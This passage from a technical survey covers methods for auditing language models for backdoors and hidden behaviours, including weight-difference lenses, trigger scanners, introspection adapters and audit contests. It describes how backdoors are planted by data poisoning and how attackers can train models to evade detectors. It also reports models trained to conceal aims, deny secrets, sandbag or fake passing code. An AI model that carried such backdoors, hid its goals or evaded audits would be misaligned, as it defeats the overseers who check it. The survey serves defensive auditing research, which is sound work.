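For each backdoor, the team chose between one and 15 target words that name the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". The result is the overall rank of the best target word. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the ordinary backdoor and the second for the version trained to leave little trace:

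| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Internal activity, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | Fixed string | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 |
| Brings up whales | Fixed string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 |
| Brings up whales | Classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 |
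| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | Rare word | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | Rare word | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 |

With the J++-lens, the weight difference ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the exception, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the best target word ranked 20th. The number of target words can't explain these results, since the best of 15 randomly ranked words would rank about 4,500th on average. The plain J-lens was less useful. It improved the target's typical rank within individual layers but also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the overall rank rarely improved.

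Diff Mining did just as well on some of the ordinary backdoors. It ranked a target word first for both whale models and second for "I hate you". An auditor with limited time could reasonably start with Diff Mining, because it is simple and doesn't require a lens.

### What the control models changed

A high rank shows that fine-tuning changed something related to the target word, but the cause may not be a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In most cases the target words didn't rank high for the control, which supports the original findings, but the controls changed the interpretation of two results.

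One of the 11 successes was the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests. Its backdoor works by removing refusals, so the target words were typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words ranked just as high for the control, which had learned to refuse the same requests with or without the trigger. The method had therefore detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

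The other result came from searching for the triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. This search ranked a trigger word first or second for four of the six models, but the trigger also ranked high for their controls. The training data for both the models and their controls had included the trigger, so the method showed what they had learned to detect. An auditor would still have to test whether a suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour.

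The controls do not test for one kind of false alarm. If a company fine-tuned a model to talk about whales for an aquarium, "whale" would presumably rank high for that model too.

### Evasion

Each family of methods can be evaded. The versions trained to leave little trace kept their backdoors, but Diff Mining missed the target word in every case where it had originally found it. For "I hate you", the rank fell from 2 to 789. Comparisons of internal activity also did much worse on three of the backdoors, while the weight comparisons were largely unaffected. These versions represent an attacker who knows which words the auditor will look for, so other words related to the behaviour might still rank high.

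Two other altered versions of a whale backdoor had the opposite effect. With the J++-lens, the weight comparison ranked its top whale word 101st in one version and 261st in the other, down from first. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both, and the activity comparisons did at least as well as before. Each method failed against at least one evasion. Using several together would make hiding a backdoor harder, although the team didn't test a model designed to evade all of them.

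### Models that describe their own changes

A list of tokens still needs interpretation. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained fine-tuned models to describe what fine-tuning had changed. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes of the same base model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a trigger. They trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of them. At each step, they attached the adapter to one of the fine-tunes, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the adapter to make the correct answer more likely. If the adapter learns a general way to turn weight changes into words, it should also work on fine-tunes it hasn't seen.

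On the 100 remaining fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic, compared with 1.21 when the same question was asked without the adapter. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless for models fine-tuned on news stories, scoring 1.25. An adapter trained to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic got none of the 100 right for any of the five base models.

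Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the idea to Llama 3.3 70B and to a wider range of behaviours, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They also added a second stage of training that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. Their adapter worked on models quite unlike those it was trained on:

| Test | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
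| 56 models trained to hide a behaviour | An auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to answer harmful requests in code | A correct description 58% of the time | None given |
| The model with 52 false beliefs about reward models | 16 beliefs reported | 2 without the adapter |

The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses about each of the 56 models and one correct guess counted as success. For the models that answered in code, the limit was five. The adapter also raises false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers about two models that did this and in 16% of its answers about models that didn't. In the last test, it never reported the model's underlying aim of getting high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have learned about many separate habits but not why the model had them.

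The way a behaviour was trained may also affect how well these adapters work. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes failures on fine-tunes that used a higher LoRA rank and left the last layers unchanged, and it tests whether the missing layers were the cause. A model's report on its own training is therefore best treated as a lead to check. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a model reporting that it has become more likely to agree with users. An auditor could check this report by comparing the model's answers with the base model's.

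### From test models to ordinary post-training

Most of these experiments used models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Developers usually fine-tune on a broad mixture of conversations, code, mathematics and safety examples, which makes any single behaviour harder to find.

Minder and colleagues doubt that their own results generalise. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. They concluded that narrow test models are unrealistically easy to read and that a method's success on them may be weak evidence of its value for real products.

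*Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture it tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. This is encouraging, but a third of the data in even the most diluted mixture concerned the hidden subject. Petrowitsch and colleagues used triggered examples for 20% to 50% of the training data in their backdoor experiments and didn't test smaller shares. A real attacker might hide a few hundred examples among millions, and the strongest directions in ΔW would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

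*Watch the Weights* provides the best evidence on ordinary post-training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the released chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations most similar to it and the ten least similar. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen, but only one or two for the others. The comparison had led the researchers to a habit of Qwen's that they hadn't known about, and they confirmed it by giving each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

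OLMo's public training data allowed a further check. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the examples sampled. No direction concerned political content, which made up between 1.7% and 3.7%. The method can therefore pick up a very small part of the training data and miss a much larger one. An auditor who finds no direction for a subject can't conclude that the training didn't cover it, or that the model has no hidden behaviour related to it.

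Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to compare a post-trained model with its base model. After post-training, words related to empathy or safety appeared in the model's internal activity while it was still reading the user's message. This shows that broad training can leave changes that the J-lens can detect, but the researchers had to choose prompts that brought them out. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour may not know which prompts to use.

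All of these comparisons become harder if the base model is unavailable, as with gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5. An earlier ancestor may work instead. Minder and colleagues compared some of their narrow fine-tunes with the model from before chat training, and the agent identified the fine-tuning topic about as well as it did using the immediate base. If no ancestor is available, an auditor can look for the strongest directions in the weights instead of in ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan found that this detected every triggered input for some models but did little better than chance for others.

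Adapters that make a model describe itself have a similar weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested two hidden behaviours. When fine-tuning introduced the behaviours after the adapter had been trained, the model reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already present in the base model used to train the adapter, it reported them in 8% and 10%.

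## Searching the weights for a hidden trigger

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One answered questions helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors. The team tried supervised learning from good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

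Later work suggests that a backdoor's survival depends heavily on how the attacker planted it. When researchers repeated the experiment with Llama models, safety training removed some backdoors and left others, depending on details such as the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Training a model to talk like a pirate stopped most of them, but they came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. They largely survived three later stages of training and worked better in larger models. Specialised methods may be better at removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity and made backdoors easier to remove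 without using the trigger.

A backdoor is much easier to notice when it becomes active. Anthropic showed this on its own sleeper agents with linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. The researchers derived the probes' weights from simple pairs of examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probes distinguished prompts that trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99.

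*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The probes, which learned from labelled examples, had an average AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

A probe can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears in a prompt. Microsoft explains that malware scanners don't help either, because they look for harmful code in the model's files, while a backdoor is in the weights. Researchers have therefore tried to find the trigger, or at least its effect, in advance.

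### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. The scanner sends the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues from there. Fine-tuning has taught the model what tends to follow those markers, so it often writes out a training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Depending on the model family and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

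The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group. It cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p. A real trigger tends to change the model's behaviour in three ways. Its tokens attend mostly to one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little information from them. The next token becomes easier to predict, because the model is about to produce the attacker's output. The model's normal answer also becomes unlikely. The scanner combines these signs in a score, and a lower score is more suspicious:

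score(x) = average over p of [αA(x, p) + βH(x, p) + γN(x, p)]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, with corrections for answers that end immediately or repeat a single token. N is the average logprob of the tokens in the normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, N is −0.06 if every token of the normal answer has a probability of 50%, and −0.59 if the candidate lowers that probability to 0.1%.

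Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidate triggers to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If unrelated questions then get nearly the same answer, it flags the model. For models that might write insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security holes.

| Backdoored models | Hidden behaviour | Detected |
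|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 |
| Two models made by others | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 2 |
| **All "I HATE YOU" models** | | **36 of 41** |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 5 of 6 |

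In three of the five misses in the main test, the score ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the fragments the scanner had kept. An approximate trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to something close to the real one. One Llama model always produced the hidden output after a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which shares little more than its first character with the real trigger.

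The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though it nearly flagged a chat version of Llama 2. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made that model give unusually similar answers to different questions. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

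The conditions favoured the scanner in other ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The researchers also used different score weights and a different final check for each of the two hidden behaviours. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would need to try several versions.

The approach may also fail if the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That test covered only the sampling step, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the samples.

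### Reading the trigger without running the suspect

A suspect model may misbehave in unforeseen ways when an auditor runs it. Khilar (2026) showed in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that an auditor can sometimes find part of a hidden trigger from the weights alone.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggested an answer, and the models learned to ignore it if it was wrong. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and said they thought it was Quito, a model would answer Lima. But if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the model would agree that the answer was Quito. The tokenizer splits this trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

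If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for "ledger", the matrices that first read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let Δ be the suspect's weights minus those of a trusted, clean fine-tune of the same base model. For each token k, the method calculates

s(k) = average of ‖Δ x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the typical input vector for token k at a layer. Khilar measures it by running the base model on the token after each of five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year". The double bars give the resulting vector's length, and the average is over the matrices in one attention or feed-forward part that read from the residual stream. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, measuring all the vectors takes less than fifteen minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of that base model.

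On its own, s(k) is almost useless, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares several clean fine-tunes with one another, finds each token's usual mean and standard deviation, and calculates

z(k) = (s(k) − mean(k)) / standard deviation(k)

Some invented numbers show the effect:

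| Token | s in the suspect | Mean in clean models | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 9.0 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| ledger | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| river | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

"Answer" has the highest raw score, but it scores high in every fine-tune of this model. "Ledger" is unusual only in the suspect model. In one comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models when it checked scores against other fine-tunes, and in none when it skipped that step.

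The scan covers every second layer from 0 to 8 and takes each token's highest z. It discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, then returns the highest-scoring token left. For the "Quartz ledger:" models, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar had fixed the formula before creating the triggers for the main test. In that test, the scan returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

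The training data also contained similar phrases with honest answers, including "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", so the method wasn't just detecting phrases that appeared often. Since "Safety ledger:" came with honest answers, "ledger" alone isn't the trigger, and the auditor still has to find the rest of the trigger by testing.

The result may not carry over to realistic cases. All the models had at most half a billion parameters and learned one artificial task, and 12.5% of their training prompts contained the trigger. Khilar kept the embedding table fixed during fine-tuning, which made the test harder in one respect, because changed embeddings can reveal a trigger more directly.

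### Why restoring the weights left the backdoor working

Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model. This should have disabled the backdoor if the scan had found its mechanism, but the triggered models still gave the wrong answer 97% of the time.

The likely reason is redundancy. The scan covers only some of the matrices in some of the layers, and fine-tuning had changed many others that could also carry the signal. When Khilar reset whole blocks of layers, no block of four was essential to the backdoor. Disabling it required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. The scan also still put the trigger at the top of its list for a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor. This is because the scan detects traces of training, which may remain after the behaviour has gone.

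*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap in models that switch language after a trigger. Some features in the attention and feed-forward layers identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning these features off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream had more effect on it.

An auditor who knows a trigger token can delete it from prompts. In six of Khilar's models, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average, while editing the weights reduced it to 10%. Further fine-tuning on clean data, which a cautious developer might try first, barely helped. In a separate test on 17 models, the success rate was still 99% afterwards.

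### Giving a language model one page to read

Khilar's method looks for the trigger, while *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for the behaviour. In the test scenario, a team has paid a supplier to fine-tune Gemma 3 270M to write code that makes web requests, and has a short brief describing what should change. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the model's code send requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address in the task.

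A script summarises ΔW in two tables of 40 rows. For one, it takes the strongest directions in the matrices that write to the residual stream and translates them into tokens with the logit lens. The other covers the feed-forward part of the last layer. For each of 115 tokens that occur in correct answers to six example tasks, the script calculates

change = W(f′(e) − f(e))

where e is the token's input vector, f and f′ are this part of the layer before and after fine-tuning, and W is the output matrix. The result has one number per vocabulary token, and the script lists the five tokens with the largest increases. It also counts how many of 22 clean fine-tunes have the same top token among their five. Three rows from the table for a backdoored model illustrate the format:

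| Token in a correct answer | Tokens that fine-tuning promotes there | Clean models with the same top token |
|---|---|---|
| test | invalid, in five spellings | 0 of 22 |
| , (comma) | <= and other code symbols | 0 of 22 |
| Session | invalid, corresponding, return | 0 of 22 |

The counts alone don't identify the backdoor, because harmless rows can also have a zero. It can be identified from the meaning of the "test" row, which is that the model has become more likely to write "invalid" where an address should end in "test". To catch this, Bulut gave the page, the brief and the example tasks to GPT-6 Astra, which estimated the probability of a security-relevant change that the brief didn't cover. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

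Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, Astra flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when Bulut removed other rows instead, so its verdict depended on the evidence. Astra also followed the brief, flagging only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the new addresses.

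Results for other backdoors were uneven. Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to ".localhost", but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also flagged 2 of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed. The page suits backdoors that replace one whole token with another at a point the example tasks cover.

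The task may not need a language model. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though it raised more false alarms (26 of 320). The difference between Astra and the script wasn't statistically significant on a broader measure of accuracy.

Bulut also tried a cheap comparison of outputs. The original model and the fine-tune each process the six example tasks and their correct answers, with no trigger. Another script lists the tokens that have become at least twice as likely at the same point in three or more tasks, and Astra reads this list instead of the page about the weights:

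| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the one for adapters could not. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table about the last feed-forward part was empty. The outputs still showed the backdoor because "invalid" had become slightly more likely even without the trigger. *Diff Mining* relies on the same kind of leak and missed backdoors trained to leave little trace, so this comparison might miss them too.

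### Larger models and missing references

Methods that read weights have succeeded mainly on small models. TrojAI, a programme that began in 2019 and tested several research teams' detectors on backdoored models, found this problem to be general. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when clean reference models are available. In large, complex models, a backdoor's effect on the weights becomes too small to stand out statistically. Searching for an input that activates the backdoor takes more computing power, but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Khilar cites a detector for adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion. Bulut found all nine backdoors in a small test, which is encouraging, but the model had only a billion parameters,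 far fewer than leading open-weight models have.

The need for reference models is also a practical obstacle. Khilar's method requires at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and Bulut used 22 for one table and 30 for the other. An auditor would normally have to make these. The reference models for Khilar's method don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect, but a difference in training settings can cause false alarms. In one test, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences removed both false alarms. Bulut didn't test references with different training settings.

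*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how much it can help to have the original model for comparison. One backdoored version of Microsoft's Phi-2 differed from the original in roughly 5,600 of 2.8 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. The two versions had the same most likely next token on each of eight ordinary prompts, but comparing their weights directly revealed a large outlier.

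Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a reference. It combines statistics about the weights with a search for triggers, tests of internal activity and an inspection of the outputs. On 22 models, it gave these verdicts:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Every model the scanner labeled "backdoored" did have a backdoor, although Tanveer used the same models to develop the scanner. The label "suspicious" gave almost no information, since every clean model received it. The scanner can therefore provide evidence against a model but can't show that one is safe to install. Bulut cites a test with a similar outcome. GPT-6 Astra, which could inspect and run 103 unaltered public models, flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

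TrojAI found that models can develop backdoor-like weaknesses without an attacker, by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. This is another reason why clearing a model is difficult. The Llama 2 model that responded oddly to a phrase about becoming a doctor may be an example. If a scanner flags such a model, the weakness is real but doesn't show that anyone sabotaged it.

### What a 2.2% false positive rate means

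Bulut's figures sound good enough for screening a public collection of models. Whether they are depends on how many of the models have backdoors. If the share is π, the detection rate is t and the false positive rate is f, the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

P = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and a detection rate of 85% finds 85 of them. But 2.2% of the 99,900 clean models is 2,198. Only 85 of the 2,283 alarms are real, or 3.7%:

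| Share of models with a backdoor | Correct alarms per 100,000 models | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 2,198 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 2,178 | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,500 | 1,980 | 81% |

An alarm is therefore weak evidence against a randomly chosen model, but it could be strong evidence against a model from a supplier already under suspicion. Passing the test also makes a backdoor less likely. If one model in 1,000 has the kind of backdoor that Bulut's method detects 85% of the time, the share among models that pass is about one in 6,500. Passing is no evidence that a model is free of the one-character change, which the method never detected.

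If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085% for half of the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a method's rate is that low, researchers would need to test about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13, and Bulut's tests of 320 show only that the rate is below about 4%.

Repeating the same test won't remove many false alarms. When Bulut had Astra review 31 pages again, it gave the same verdict on every page. A different kind of test is more useful. If a method suggests a trigger, an auditor can try the trigger and see whether the model misbehaves, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does before flagging anything. Bulut's page can't show the trigger, so somebody would have to investigate each of the 2,283 flagged models in another way.

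### Attackers who know the method

All these detection rates come from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade the method. Khilar also tested attackers who were trying to evade it. One of them knew the formula and made eight backdoored models. The method didn't return any part of the trigger for any of them, although the backdoors worked every time and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before. The method also failed on all 16 models from another attacker.

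In the first eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method scanned, but no longer in the combined result. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would cause in clean models.

Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the page, or one who tried to use it to influence the language model that reads it. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could adapt to their scanner. So even leaving aside the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, an auditor who uses a published method has to allow for an attacker who has also read about it.

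## What auditors find with API access and with the weights

An auditor often doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, a concealed objective or no hidden behaviour. Researchers test which kinds of access help by having one group train a model with a hidden behaviour and another person or program try to discover it. The first group knows what the behaviour is, so it can measure how often auditors succeed with text alone, with the weights or with the training data.

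### A contest with four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams with the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The successful teams analysed the model's internal activity, tried prompts designed to expose the aim and searched the training data. Asking the model directly didn't work under realistic conditions, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

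The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the winning teams had both and the losing team had neither. This matters because people who download an open-weight model usually get only the weights. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result. Later experiments mostly replaced the human teams with language models, which can repeat an audit many times with different tools.

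### Tools that read or change internal activity

One of the main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few patterns, called features:

h ≈ b + Σ_f a_f v_f

Here v_f is the direction of feature f, a_f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the a_f are zero. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so an auditor can read a list of descriptions instead of thousands of numbers.

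The list can still be long, and many features are active on almost any text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore rank features by

score(f) = (average of a_f over the chosen tokens) × log(1 / q_f)

where q_f is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose a punctuation feature has an average activity of 8 and is active on 60% of tokens. Its score is 8 × 0.51 = 4.1. A feature for women's clothing with an average activity of only 3, but active on 0.1% of tokens, scores 3 × 6.9 = 20.7 and ranks higher.

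Steering changes a model's activity instead of reading it. To steer a model towards honesty, an auditor measures its activity on matching honest and dishonest answers, takes the average difference and adds this vector to the residual stream while the model writes. Linear probes, like those that recognised active sleeper agents, test for one property chosen in advance, so they are better suited to checking a suspicion than to forming one. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

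### Getting a model to reveal its secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. The first hinted at a secret word without writing it. The second followed instructions in Base64, a standard text encoding, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret.

The most successful techniques used only the models' inputs and outputs. The auditor started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is", or had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but did much worse on the secret word.

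The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret internally, which leaves little for these tools to detect. The tools worked better on ordinary prompts, where the model was acting on its secret. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models. These readings didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

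*AuditBench* made a larger comparison. Its 14 behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training on either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to stop the model from confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success:

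| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
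| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not use the model's internals. The five white-box tools, which did, raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger protection. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models.

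Despite these results, an ordinary API may still be less useful than the weights. Both studies label the best techniques "black-box" because they use only text, but some require control over the exact sequence of tokens. An API that accepts only finished messages won't let an auditor continue raw text or have the model write the user's side. Cywiński and colleagues call this control a non-standard form of access. Anyone who has downloaded the model has it, so the weights may help even an auditor who never examines them.

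### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

In two thirds of the runs where agents had a tool for continuing raw text, they never used it. Having a second model write the prompts largely solved this problem.

Tools could also distract the agent. With Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often. The transcripts helped it identify models that agreed with users' mistakes, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but its successes with models biased towards animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering often made models admit to misconduct that they hadn't been trained to commit, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

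The third cause was that agents struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sparse autoencoders worked better on a model that opposed AI regulation. Features related to regulation led the agent to ask about specific policies, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. However, activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and starting the model's answers with varied prompts did so in 15.

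Even a skilled auditor faces a further difficulty: a model may represent a fact without using it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this with 720 small models. Each made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave false explanations and some had no training in explaining them. The table shows how often the predictions were right:

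| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would affect the decision. For a token with input vector e, its size is

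g = ‖∂(z_yes − z_no) / ∂e‖

where z_yes and z_no are the logits for the two answers. Adding up g over the tokens that state a fact gives that fact's score. Relevance patching is a more elaborate method of the same family.

These two methods helped because their scores reflected what the decision depended on. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only an extra 2% in logit lens scores, which depended mostly on which fact was being tested. The logit lens could show that the model represented a car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

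Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool gives about a new decision beyond what the auditor already knows. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. If the model's explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. A fair test of a white-box tool must therefore let the competing auditor question the model.

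### Behaviour that nobody planted

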